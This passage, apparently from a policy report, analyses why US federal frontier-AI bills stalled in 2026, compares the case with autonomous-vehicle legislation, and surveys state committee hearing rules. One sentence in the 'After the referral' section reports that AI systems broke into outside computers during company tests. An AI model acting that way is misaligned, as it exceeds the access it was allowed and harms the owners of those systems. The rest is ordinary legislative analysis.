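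The draft also included several other members' bills, on subjects such as fraud, whistleblowers and data-centre energy, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The table below matches some of the draft's contents with House committees. The matches are inferred from the committees' usual subjects, because the sponsors never introduced the draft as a single bill.

| Part of the draft | Committee it would probably have brought in |
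| --- | --- |
| Safety duties for large developers, and preemption | Energy and Commerce |
| Federal AI testing centre, national research computing, research on liquid cooling | Science, Space, and Technology |
| AI education and data on changes in the workforce | Education and Workforce |
| Extension of a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats | Homeland Security, and Judiciary because the law gives protection from antitrust suits |
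| Fraud deterrence | Judiciary |

Congress had struggled to give the 2015 cybersecurity law a long renewal, partly because some members objected to the Homeland Security agency involved. Attaching the renewal to an AI bill would have brought in at least one more committee and an old dispute unrelated to AI.

Critics objected to the draft immediately, mostly over preemption. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake". The AFL-CIO and the ACLU also opposed it. A House Democratic commission on AI, led by Ted Lieu and two colleagues, said the draft was not a suitable basis for talks. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called the draft a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it", but thought that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would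 be an excellent first step.

Scalise's objection was about who would write the bill. On June 9, he told reporters that he would look to Energy and Commerce and its chair, Brett Guthrie, for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Scalise supported preemption, the most disputed provision, so he was closer to Obernolte on it than most Democrats were. This is the clearest evidence from the spring that jurisdiction mattered by itself. The majority leader helps decide what reaches the floor, and he was telling other members which committee's bill he intended to take seriously. Trahan was more optimistic that day and thought something had to happen before the end of the year, as Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026) reported.

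The Science Committee went ahead with the parts of the subject that were clearly in its jurisdiction. On June 25 it approved ten bills, and the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026) gives several of the votes: 35–0 for standards on labelling AI-generated content, 29–0 for the AI testing centre and 34–1 for measuring data centres' energy and water use. Most of the ten would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology or the National Science Foundation run research, training or voluntary programmes. The descriptions mention no binding duties on AI companies, which would have given Energy and Commerce a reason to claim a bill.

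The committee kept those margins partly by putting off disagreements. The testing centre had up to $10 million for 2026, and the bill authorized $20 million a year. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but worried about the bill's later progress, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had planned an amendment on data centres' effects on nearby communities. She told the committee that the majority had threatened to pull the bill if she offered it, and she didn't. Babin replied that he encouraged "robust debate" but that members should not assume the committee would take up every amendment.

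A near-unanimous committee vote normally makes a bill a good candidate for the House's fast procedure, and Krehbiel would have expected it to reassure other members. The ten Science bills had near-unanimous committee votes but had not received a floor vote by mid-September.

On July 1, Guthrie did not rule out a broader bill, saying that people should not "count out" a regulatory framework in 2026 and that the bipartisan proposal could be a good starting point (Whitford 2026, *US Rep. Guthrie says 'don't count out' AI regulatory framework this year*). Three weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. A release collected in Capitol Releases' *What They're Saying* describes it as an updated version of the draft's "Commerce-focused portions". That put the bill before the chair Scalise had named.

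The preemption provision also changed. It covered fewer kinds of state law, but Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that it no longer had an end date. Some press accounts in September still described the three-year limit from the June draft. A sponsor who narrows a bill to suit one committee can lose support elsewhere. Here, the safety groups that disliked a temporary ban on state laws now faced a permanent one.

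### After the referral

By September 2026, AI companies had disclosed that their systems had broken into outside computers during tests, and Anthropic's chief executive had called for the industry to slow down. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes growing alarm that month. If outside pressure could push a bill through committee, this was a good time for it.

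On September 15, Johnson told reporters that AI companies did not need the government to slow them down. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). President Trump had called the warnings a "hoax" and written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted Congress to act immediately.

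Two days later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer and none had reached the House floor. The ten Science bills probably account for most of them. The next day, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* that the House had gone home early and would not return until after the November elections.

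On September 29, AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump at the White House. Johnson attended and promised "steady hands" but did not promise legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, adds that Energy and Commerce chair Guthrie said in September that the FRONTIER Act would no longer advance. The article summarizes *New York Times* reporting without quoting the remark or giving its exact date, so it is poor evidence that Guthrie formally gave up on the bill, which would be a sharp turn from his position in July. Either way, the bill did not get out of his committee.

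In November, Trahan and Obernolte released a revised outline. According to Faisal, it would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. The July bill had an under secretary, a more senior official, in that role. Developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue would have to submit to outside evaluations, and the government could order corrections if a developer left serious risks unaddressed. Because the office would still be in the Commerce Department, the outline would probably go to the same primary committee.

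Three other members, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19. A new bipartisan caucus of about two dozen House members was looking for common ground among the proposals.

### Turf, preemption or the president

Faisal argues that bills stall before they get a hearing because several committees share jurisdiction over AI and their leaders compete for control and credit. Some evidence supports this. Scalise preferred one committee's chair to the sponsors of the leading draft, and Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the problem serious enough to propose a new select committee.

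But the FRONTIER Act went to only two committees, and one of them had just approved closely related legislation without a dissenting vote. That left its primary committee, Energy and Commerce, as the only obstacle. Getting stuck there was ordinary gatekeeping, and it would have happened under a single referral too.

Turf disputes also don't easily explain what happened to the ten Science bills. The committee with the main claim to them had approved them, mostly without opposition, but they didn't get time on the House floor. Energy and Commerce did get floor time for its bills, and the House passed the KIDS Act in June and the Ratepayer Protection Act, which concerns who pays for the electricity that data centres use, on September 16. This difference could reflect favouritism toward Energy and Commerce, which would support the turf explanation, or leaders facing an election may have wanted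 votes on children and electric bills more than on technical standards. Two bills are too few to tell which. The Ratepayer bill then stalled in the Senate on September 30, when Democrats blocked a move to take it up, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Blasts Senate Democrats for Failing to Protect Americans*.

The Senate is the best comparison, because it usually sends a bill to one committee. Commerce had the main jurisdiction over AI there. Its chair, Ted Cruz, was working on a bill, as was the majority leader, John Thune, with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that Thune thought guardrails for the most advanced models "make sense". A bill could hardly have had an easier path through committee. Yet by mid-September the senators had not released a text, and Cruz doubted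 whether the two parties could agree. That month, Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills, which would not have needed to go through committee.

Lawmakers disagreed mostly about preemption and how strong the federal rules replacing state law should be. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce, opposed overriding the states if the federal standard was weak. House Democrats on the AI commission objected to the June draft for similar reasons. Republicans such as Scalise regarded state laws as a threat to innovation. A bill that overrides state laws and requires little of companies would lose the Democratic votes needed to reach 60 in the Senate, while one that requires a lot of companies would lose Johnson and probably Trump. This disagreement is enough to stop a bill even if every committee chair cooperates.

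Trump's position also worked against the bill. His administration asked Congress for an AI law in March, but he objected to controls on American AI companies, and the FRONTIER Act's safety duties are such controls. Because he might veto the bill, members had good reason to doubt that a hard vote on it would achieve anything.

Some Democrats also had a reason to wait. According to an analysis on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Lieu thought the party should hold off until it had more leverage after the elections. In June he was promising Jeffries a Democratic framework by the end of the year.

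Committee turf and policy are hard to separate completely, because several proposals name different departments. The FRONTIER Act gives the work to Commerce, where Trahan wants it "out in the open" and away from the national security agencies. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models. Lieu's bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down. Each choice reflects a real view about what kind of danger AI is, but each would also strengthen a different committee's claim to the subject, so a chair who argues for one department may be both sincere and protecting territory.

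Disagreement over preemption and the leaders' reluctance seem to have been the main obstacles. Committee turf was a smaller one that mattered most in June, when it kept the Obernolte–Trahan draft from becoming the House's main bill. Committee rivalry delays a bill only as long as the leaders tolerate it. Johnson had the power to set deadlines for Science, press Guthrie for a markup or bring a text to the floor through the Rules Committee, but he wanted companies to regulate themselves.

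The new Congress will partly test whether leaders' opposition or disputes over committee jurisdiction did more to block frontier AI legislation in 2026. Every pending bill expires in early January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and Frank Pallone is expected to replace Guthrie as chair of Energy and Commerce. The committees' jurisdictions will overlap roughly as they do now, and Trump will still be president. If a frontier AI bill then passes the House quickly, the old leaders' opposition will look like the main obstacle of 2026. Disputes over jurisdiction will be a more convincing explanation than they are now if rival Democratic chairs hold up a bill that their party is willing to pass.

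## Narrowing a bill to fit one committee: the autonomous-vehicle record

Sponsors who expect several committees to fight over a bill can cut the parts that fall outside one committee's jurisdiction. Obernolte and Trahan partly did this with the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and as a result it was referred to only a few committees, but it got no markup. Sponsors of bills on autonomous vehicles, which drive themselves for all or part of a trip, have used the tactic for much longer. States have passed laws on these vehicles since 2011, a longer record than for any other use of AI. In Congress, the tactic helped a bill pass the House in six weeks in 2017, but as of 2026 there is still no general federal law on autonomous vehicles.

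### The states went first

In 2011, the Transportation Committee of Nevada's Assembly introduced AB 511, which became the first state law on autonomous vehicles. Google, which was testing self-driving cars, lobbied for it. The bill gave privileges to drivers of alternative-fuel cars, and it directed the Department of Motor Vehicles to write rules for autonomous vehicles and create a licence endorsement for their operators. The legislators decided very little about the technology and left the details to the department, which already registered cars and licensed drivers.

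Florida and California followed in 2012. California's SB 1298 also left the rules to the state's motor vehicle department, but it required anyone testing a vehicle to show $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee. That requirement took up one clause in a motor-vehicle law, though another committee could have handled insurance in a separate bill.

Governor Doug Ducey opened Arizona's roads to testing by executive order in 2015, so the state did not need a committee at first. Texas passed a permissive law in 2017 and barred its cities from adding their own rules. In 2025 the Texas legislature required companies to get state authorisation before running driverless vehicles commercially.

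By May 2026, 35 states allowed some form of testing or deployment of autonomous trucks, according to Rep. Vince Fong's *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (2026). Fong, a California Republican, used the figure to argue that state laws conflict and that Congress should replace them. The count combines testing with full deployment, so it overstates how many states allow trucks to drive with nobody inside.

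A count like this can't show why some bills passed and others failed. Jacobson and colleagues' case studies don't cover vehicles, but their survey found little concern about them, which fits the early laws, since those were mostly permissive. Few people stood to lose from those laws at the time, and a motor vehicle agency was an obvious choice to do the work.

### California's trucks

Trucks were a harder case because many people drive them for a living. California's motor vehicle department had kept vehicles over 10,000 pounds out of its autonomous-vehicle programme. In 2023 Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, a Democrat, introduced AB 316, which would have required a trained human operator in any autonomous vehicle of that size. The Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, campaigned for the bill, and both chambers passed it by wide margins.

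Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. He argued that the motor vehicle department already had enough authority to regulate the trucks, and he directed the state's labour agency to study the effect on jobs, in effect splitting the bill's subject between two agencies. The legislature passed a similar bill, AB 2286, in 2024, and he vetoed that too.

The California and Nevada bills are the best available contrast between a bill that stayed a transport matter and one that also became a labour matter, but they don't show that committees made the difference. California's AB 316 restricted a technology, whereas Nevada's bill permitted one. Union support helped AB 316 through the legislature, but the governor vetoed it after every committee had finished, so a friendlier committee would not have changed the outcome.

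The labour question has since come up elsewhere. In Washington, D.C., three union locals, one each for truck drivers, building and service workers, and transit workers, testified against a bill to permit deployment (Walford 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth 2026) describes public wariness, opposition and lawsuits as the trucks move from testing to regular use. Virginia has not had driverless cars on its roads, and its legislators expect to take up the subject in 2027 (Pope 2026, *Virginia doesn't have driverless cars yet*). They will probably hear from more opponents than Nevada's legislators did in 2011.

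### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2017

The first serious federal bill on autonomous vehicles started in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which has jurisdiction over car safety and over the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that writes safety standards for new vehicles. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, chaired the subcommittee that wrote it. On July 25, 2017, he and Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat, introduced H.R. 3388 as a placeholder to give the committee a bill to mark up while the two parties kept negotiating the actual text. Eno Center for Transportation's *House Energy & Commerce Unanimously Passes AV Bill* (2017) reports that the talks lasted until the last minute. The committee approved the negotiated bill 54–0 on July 27.

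The bill would have barred states from regulating "the design, construction, or performance" of automated vehicles, as quoted in Safe Home Alabama's *House Passes Major Piece of Driverless Vehicle Legislation*. It would also have let each manufacturer sell many more cars that don't meet existing safety standards, such as cars without a steering wheel. FreightWaves reports limits of 25,000 cars in the first year and 100,000 within three years.

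In return, manufacturers would have had to plan for cybersecurity and tell customers how they used personal data. The privacy duty was one of four notable changes the full committee made to the subcommittee's draft in eight days, according to Jones Day's *SELF DRIVE Act Cruises from Committee to Full House* (2017). Another provision, largely unrelated to automation, would have required new passenger cars to remind drivers to check the back seat. The Republican Study Committee's *H.R. 3388 — SELF DRIVE Act* (2017) put the cost to the government at $10 million over five years.

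House leaders brought the bill to the floor on September 6 under the fast procedure, and it passed by voice vote. Critics outside the committee had one short debate to raise objections and could not offer amendments.

Some labour and safety groups opposed the bill, as Minott (2017) recorded that month in *Self-Driving Car Legislation*. The unanimous committee vote meant only that no member thought their objections justified voting against the bill.

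### Why the bill left out trucks

The bill covered any "highly automated vehicle" but defined the term to exclude commercial motor vehicles. This left out trucks over 10,000 pounds, vehicles built for more than ten passengers, and vehicles carrying hazardous materials.

Jurisdiction gave the sponsors a good reason to leave driverless trucks out of the bill. An article on the Teamsters website (2017) pointed out that trucking belonged to another committee, Transportation and Infrastructure. That committee oversees the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates truck operation, including drivers' hours and licences. A section on driverless trucks would therefore have brought in the second committee. Without one, the bill went to Energy and Commerce alone.

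The other explanation is labour politics. Heavy Duty Trucking cited reports that the sponsors had cut commercial vehicles "as a sop to labor unions", and the Teamsters had lobbied hard that summer to keep trucks out of the bill. The day after the committee vote, the union praised the House members for excluding them (Shepardson, 2017). Safe Home Alabama's page gives a similar explanation, linking the exclusion to the search for bipartisan votes.

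Both explanations predict the same House bill, so the House record can't distinguish between them. The Senate record is more useful because the Commerce Committee there has jurisdiction over trucks as well as cars. FreightWaves reported after the House vote that the committee's chair, John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, seemed intent on including trucks. Yet the committee's leaders agreed on a bill without them, and FleetOwner's *Effort to include trucks fails before Senate panel advances autonomous bill* (2017) describes a failed attempt to put them back at the markup.

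Labour opposition was probably enough by itself to remove trucks from a federal bill in 2017. The committee boundary made the exclusion convenient in the House, and it may have influenced the Senate indirectly, since a Senate bill that included trucks would eventually have needed the House Transportation Committee's agreement. The usual account, that the sponsors dropped trucks because another committee claimed them, is incomplete at best.

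Because of the exclusion, the trucking industry got nothing from the bill, though it had wanted to be included. States would also have remained free to write their own rules for autonomous trucks, like those California's legislature passed in 2023 and 2024.

### AV START and the objections that came back

The Senate's bill was the AV START Act, sponsored by Thune and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat. The Commerce Committee approved it unanimously on October 4, 2017. The full Senate never voted on it.

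In March 2018, Democrats Dianne Feinstein, Richard Blumenthal, Edward Markey, Tom Udall and Kirsten Gillibrand wrote to the committee's leaders with their objections.

The bill would have allowed large numbers of exempt vehicles onto the roads before NHTSA had written standards for automated driving. The senators wanted the vehicles to be at least as safe as ordinary cars in the meantime. Four days after the date of the letter, an Uber test vehicle with a backup driver behind the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Senators who had been asking for caution could now cite her death.

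The bill would have preempted state safety rules immediately, while the federal rules meant to replace them were years off. If NHTSA never finished those rules, neither the states nor the federal government would have had any in place. The sponsors replied that cars cross state lines and a manufacturer can't build fifty versions of each one.

**Forced arbitration.** Companies often include a clause in their terms of service that sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Someone who taps "agree" in a driverless taxi app could lose the right to sue over an injury. The senators and the trial lawyers' association wanted the bill to prohibit this. Companies preferred to keep the clauses, and the bill's supporters worried about adding a fight over lawsuits that affects every industry.

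The objection over arbitration best fits this section's theory. Federal arbitration law belongs to the Judiciary committees, so a commerce committee has no particular reason to settle the issue. In the House, an arbitration clause might well have added Judiciary to the referral. Keeping the bill in one committee also meant leaving out the provision that some of its opponents wanted most.

Senators Blumenthal, Markey and Udall were all members of the Commerce Committee when it approved AV START without opposition. They let the bill go forward, then kept working outside the committee against the parts they disliked, because each senator has more power to delay there. The common lesson drawn from AV START, that its opponents were people the friendly committee had never heard, is therefore only partly true. The three senators' acquiescence in committee helped the sponsors much less than a vote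 of approval usually appears to.

Thune and Peters then tried to attach the bill to legislation that had to pass, first a 2018 law renewing the Federal Aviation Administration and then, in December with a revised text, the year-end spending package. Both attempts failed. Democrats took control of the House in January 2019, and both chambers had to start again. Staff from the two parties circulated drafts in 2019 and 2020 that never became a committee bill. In 2021 Thune tried to add autonomous-vehicle provisions to a large bill on science and competition with China, and the Teamsters and the trial lawyers opposed him again.

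Trial lawyers are still part of the opposition. *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (Carney, July 2026) called the industry that profits from car accidents the biggest obstacle to safer cars. It is an opinion piece in a conservative outlet, and unions and state officials are arguably at least as big an obstacle.

### The same committee, nine years later

Latta introduced a new SELF DRIVE Act, H.R. 7390, on February 5, 2026. The bill would direct NHTSA to require a "safety case" from each manufacturer, meaning a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. The argument would have to cover topics including emergency vehicles, school buses, local traffic laws and cybersecurity, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026). It would also let manufacturers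 leave out steering wheels and brake pedals, and the bill would override state laws on autonomous vehicles.

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (Bill Sponsor, 2026) was referred to Energy and Commerce and also to Foreign Affairs, likely because a short clause at the end tells the Secretary of Commerce to review a rule on connected vehicles and foreign suppliers. That rule rests on the President's emergency economic powers, which are a Foreign Affairs subject. The clause is incidental to a bill about car safety, but it put a second committee chair in a position to ask for concessions.

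The bill appears to have stalled in Energy and Commerce, not Foreign Affairs. On February 10 the Energy and Commerce subcommittee voted 12–11 to send it to the full committee. (Some press accounts, including one from Fox News, reported this as a full-committee vote.) Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had cosponsored the bill, withdrew her name and voted no, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). She still expected the parties to agree on a framework eventually. They had not done so by June, and there has been no sign of a full-committee vote since.

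In 2017 a bill with the same name and lead sponsor had left the same committee 54–0. Energy and Commerce's jurisdiction has hardly changed since then, so it can't be the only reason for that support. Three other things had changed. Robotaxis were carrying paying passengers by 2026, so members could discuss particular incidents. A Waymo car had struck a student near a school in Santa Monica without injuring them, and later in the year Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced a bill on robotaxis that get in the way of emergency crews, as ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reported. States also had laws that preemption could override, whereas many had none in 2017. And preemption had become a partisan dispute across AI policy. The vote alone can't show how much each of these changes mattered.

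The committee's leaders responded by narrowing again. Guthrie, the chair, had his own vehicle safety bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which renews NHTSA's programmes and changes how it handles recalls and crash ratings. On May 21 the committee approved it 48–1, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026). The bill had no major provisions on autonomous vehicles. Omitting that disputed subject turned a one-vote margin into a nearly unanimous vote, but the bill did not give the autonomous-vehicle industry what it wanted.

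### Trucks go through their own committee

The next day, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved a federal framework for autonomous trucks, which nobody had managed to do in 2017. The framework was part of the BUILD America 250 Act, H.R. 8870, a five-year, $580 billion renewal of highway, transit and rail programmes. The vote was 62–2.

The provisions started as Fong's AMERICA DRIVES Act. His office's summary emphasizes what companies would gain. Trucks at Level 4 or 5 on the industry's scale of automation, which need no human to take over, could cross state lines with nobody aboard, and federal law would override state requirements for a human driver. The trucks would be exempt from rules meant for people, such as drug tests and limits on driving hours. The companies and trade groups quoted in the announcement all supported the bill.

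*House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, a note by Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the committee's text in more detail. (The title is wrong. Only the committee had passed the bill.) Several of the provisions they list would matter to a truck driver:

- A truck carrying placarded hazardous materials, or a vehicle mainly carrying children, would need a human operator on board.
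- A truck at Level 3, where the system drives but a person must be ready to take over, would need a driver in the driver's seat.
- People who monitor or steer trucks remotely would need proper licences and would have to be in the United States, and their monitoring time would count against the limits on driving hours.
- An advisory committee that included labour, insurers and safety advocates would recommend further rules, including how many trucks one remote worker may supervise.

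These are the concerns one would expect from a committee that deals with drivers, unions and freight companies every year. In 2017 the sponsors handled the unions' objection by leaving trucks out of the bill, whereas in 2026 the committee with jurisdiction over trucks wrote some of the objection into the text. This is one reason to send a subject to the committee that knows its opponents, even if that committee is harder to persuade.

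The 62–2 vote is weak evidence of support for driverless trucks, however. The bill also funded roads in members' districts for five years, and few members would vote against that over one subtitle. A separate vote on the truck provisions would be better evidence, but the committee's final tally covers the whole bill.

| Bill | Committee | Vote | How far it got |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SELF DRIVE Act (2017), cars only | House Energy and Commerce | 54–0 | Passed the House, expired in the Senate |
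| AV START Act (2017), no heavy trucks | Senate Commerce | Unanimous | No floor vote |
| SELF DRIVE Act (2026) | House Energy and Commerce, in subcommittee | 12–11 | No sign of a full-committee vote |
| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (2026), no major autonomous-vehicle provisions | House Energy and Commerce | 48–1 | Reported to the House |
| BUILD America 250 Act (2026), includes trucks | House Transportation and Infrastructure | 62–2 | Reported, no floor vote |

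When the truck provisions joined the highway bill, they became subject to all of that bill's problems. House leaders planned to combine the texts of several committees. The Science Committee had approved its own transport research bill by voice vote, but in mid-June the tax committee, Ways and Means, still had to contribute. The Senate was worse off, with four committees sharing the subject: Environment and Public Works, Commerce, Finance, and Banking. Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs Environment and Public Works, blamed the delay partly on having to wait for the other three, and Sheldon Whitehouse, her committee's top Democrat, had seen "no signs of life" from them, according to Roll Call's *'Time's a-ticking' on highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026). Whitehouse also blamed Republican leaders for not settling the total amount of money.

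In July the House Transportation chair, Sam Graves, put off the floor vote until after the August recess (Ogozalek 2026, *Graves*). The Senate then voted 90–6 and the House 370–48 to extend existing surface transportation programmes to December 11, 2026 (APTA 2026, *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension*). The truck framework remained pending in the House bill.

As of early November, the full House had neither debated nor voted on the highway bill and was unlikely to, according to Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*. Davis works for Transportation for America, which wants Congress to rethink highway spending, and his complaint is not about driverless trucks. Rick Larsen, the Washington Democrat who will chair the House committee from January, wants to begin the 2027 negotiations from the 2026 text. If he does, the truck provisions could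 survive the change of party. The SELF DRIVE Act probably would not survive it in its current form, since the Democrats on the subcommittee voted against it. But as many as a third of the committee's seats will change hands, and new members may want to reopen the 2026 text.

The Senate Commerce Committee was reportedly working on one bill for both cars and trucks. It can do that without consulting another committee, as Thune could have in 2017.

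### What carries over to other AI bills

Keeping the SELF DRIVE Act in one committee worked in the House, which passed it in September 2017. It is harder to say that this caused the bill's later failure. A broader bill that covered trucks and arbitration would have faced opposition from the unions and trial lawyers sooner, and might never have reached the House floor. But facing that opposition early could have given the sponsors more time to deal with it. The Senate's sponsors were still revising their text in December 2018, weeks before it expired.

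The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap, because its lawsuit shield for assessors did not go to Judiciary. Lawyers who represent injured people, and the senators who listen to them, have good reason to raise this later. The bill also displaces some state laws, so critics could object, as they did to AV START, that states will lose their rules before anyone knows whether the federal ones are any good. The FRONTIER Act is somewhat less open to that objection than AV START was, because it creates duties for developers in the same text that overrides the states.

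The comparison with AI breaks down because vehicles already have a federal regulator. NHTSA has existed since 1970, and it can order recalls, demand crash reports and change its own standards without a new law. In July 2026 the Trump administration was drafting safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The Transportation Department has also proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*), which would give manufacturers some of what Latta's bill offers. Vehicle companies and people who want the vehicles supervised can therefore both tolerate a stalled bill. No federal agency has comparable power over a frontier AI model, so a stalled AI bill leaves much more undone.

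The federal government and the states had also divided vehicle regulation between them for about half a century. The federal government set standards for how cars are built, and the states licensed drivers, registered cars and wrote traffic law. Automation blurs this division because the software is both part of the car's design and its driver. Still, both sides in the preemption fight could start from the existing division and argue about where the software belonged. Legislators writing a general AI law have no such division to adapt. If Congress could not settle preemption for cars in nine years, an AI bill that depends on settling preemption will probably take longer than its sponsors hope.

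A general AI bill will also be harder to narrow to one committee's jurisdiction. The 2017 sponsors could exclude heavy trucks, a neighbouring committee's subject, with a definition based mostly on weight, because trucks and cars are different machines. No similar line separates the uses of a single AI model. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors partly solved this by regulating the largest developers and leaving most uses of AI to the states, but that only works for rules on how companies build and test models, not for rules on what employers, hospitals or insurers do with them.

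## Hearing rules, fiscal committees and deadlines

In most US states, a bill that falls within one committee's jurisdiction can still die there without a vote if the chair never schedules it. Other states require a hearing or a vote on every bill. California also has a fiscal committee in each chamber that decides hundreds of bills in one sitting, and most of the state's best-known AI bills have had to pass both.

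### Dying without a recorded vote

Most legislatures set dates by which committees must finish with bills, and any bill left over at the end of the session expires, so a chair can stop one by waiting. A committee can also hear witnesses and then not vote, leaders can keep an approved bill off the calendar, and the second chamber can decline to send the bill to a committee. Members often benefit when a bill dies this way, because a legislator who has told a union that he supports an AI bill and told an employers' group that he has doubts about it does not have to disappoint either one.

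The Minnesota Legislature warns the public that a bill's author is not entitled to a hearing. In Indiana, the committee chair decides whether a bill gets one. In 2019, when Republicans controlled the Indiana House, 90 percent of the bills that House Democrats wrote died without a hearing, according to Indiana Public Broadcasting.

Counts of the states that require a hearing on every bill vary by source. The North Dakota Legislative Council's *Volume of Drafting Requests and State Workflow Processes* (2024) lists 21 that do and 29 that don't. But some of its entries rest on a staff member's description of normal practice, and the Massachusetts Senate clerk added that his state has no penalty for ignoring the requirement. An older survey by NCSL, the national association of state legislatures, found only 22 chambers whose committees had to hear every bill.

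Colorado and New Hampshire have two of the firmest hearing rules. Colorado voters put theirs in the state constitution in 1988 by approving the GAVEL Amendment ("Give a Vote to Every Legislator"), according to Amanda King's *Historical Information on Specific Legislative Rules and Constitutional Provisions* (2026). Every bill must go to a committee, which must consider it on its merits and vote. A House committee had killed the legislature's own version of the proposal earlier in 1988.

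The record of Colorado's AI Act is so full because the amendment requires committees to vote on bills. When Senator Rodriguez gave up on his first revision of the act in 2025, his committee still had to vote on it, and the 5–2 tally is public. In Indiana, the bill could have lapsed without a vote. The amendment did not save the bill, however, and a Colorado committee can still kill any bill as long as its members do so openly.

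The New Hampshire House's *2025–2026 House Rules* (2025) require committees to hear each bill and report on it by a deadline. If a committee misses the deadline, the Speaker must put the bill on the calendar anyway, marked "No Recommendation". A committee can recommend setting a bill aside because of its cost, but it must give that as the reason. If a committee unanimously recommends killing a bill with no fiscal impact, the House can still dispose of it on a consent calendar, without debate, unless ten members object. NHPR's *House GOP gets new gun rule but lawmakers reject bid to scuttle* (2025) reports that Republican leaders proposed letting members kill bills without a public hearing in January 2025, and the House refused.

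### Do gatekeeping rules change what passes?

*Legislative Organization and the Second Face of Power* (2013), by Sarah Anzia and Molly Jackman, compares the procedures of state legislative chambers with their majority roll rates, the percentage of passed bills that most majority-party members voted against. Anzia and Jackman asked clerks and secretaries in all 99 chambers which procedures their chamber had and which it used in practice.

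Suppose a chamber has 100 members, 60 of them in the majority party. A bill passes 55–45 with 25 votes from the majority and 30 from the minority. Most of the majority party opposed it and lost, which counts as a roll. If a chair had kept the bill in committee, there would have been no floor vote and no roll. A party that can block bills in committee should therefore have a lower roll rate.

Roll rates were significantly lower where committees appointed by the majority could refuse to hear or report bills, or where majority leaders could keep bills off the calendar. The difference remained after Anzia and Jackman accounted for the size of the majority and for disagreement between and within the parties.

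A second study by Jackman, *The institutional foundations of majority party power* (2013), examined ways around the gatekeepers. In some chambers, a simple majority of all members can pull a bill out of committee, change the order of the calendar or vote on committee assignments. Gatekeeping almost never affected outcomes in those chambers, even though members seldom used the procedures. A chair who expects the chamber to take a bill away has good reason to release it first. South Dakota's procedure is especially strong, since one-third of a chamber's members can "smoke out" a stalled bill and send it to the floor (CSG Midwest, *Capital Closeup*, 2023).

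Most of this evidence compares different chambers at one time. Shor and Kistner point out that chambers differ in many other ways, so it is hard to attribute a result to a particular rule. Gary Cox, Thad Kousser and Mathew McCubbins avoided part of this problem by studying legislatures where control of the agenda changed while the membership stayed much the same. One case was Colorado's GAVEL Amendment. They found effects, though not enormous ones, according to adambrown.info's notes on *Party power or preferences*. *Stalemate in the States* reports that partisan gatekeeping slows policy change by more than polarization alone would predict.

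The research supports the general claim that hearing rules matter, and it suggests they matter most for bills that divide the majority party, because those are the bills on which rolls happen. AI bills often divide the majority, as Connecticut's SB 2 did.

### California's suspense file

A California bill goes first to policy committees, which judge its merits. The Assembly sends many AI bills to its Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and then to Judiciary as well if the bill allows lawsuits or imposes penalties. A bill that would cost the state money must also pass the Appropriations Committee. The Senate has its own policy and appropriations committees, so a single AI bill may need approval from six committees.

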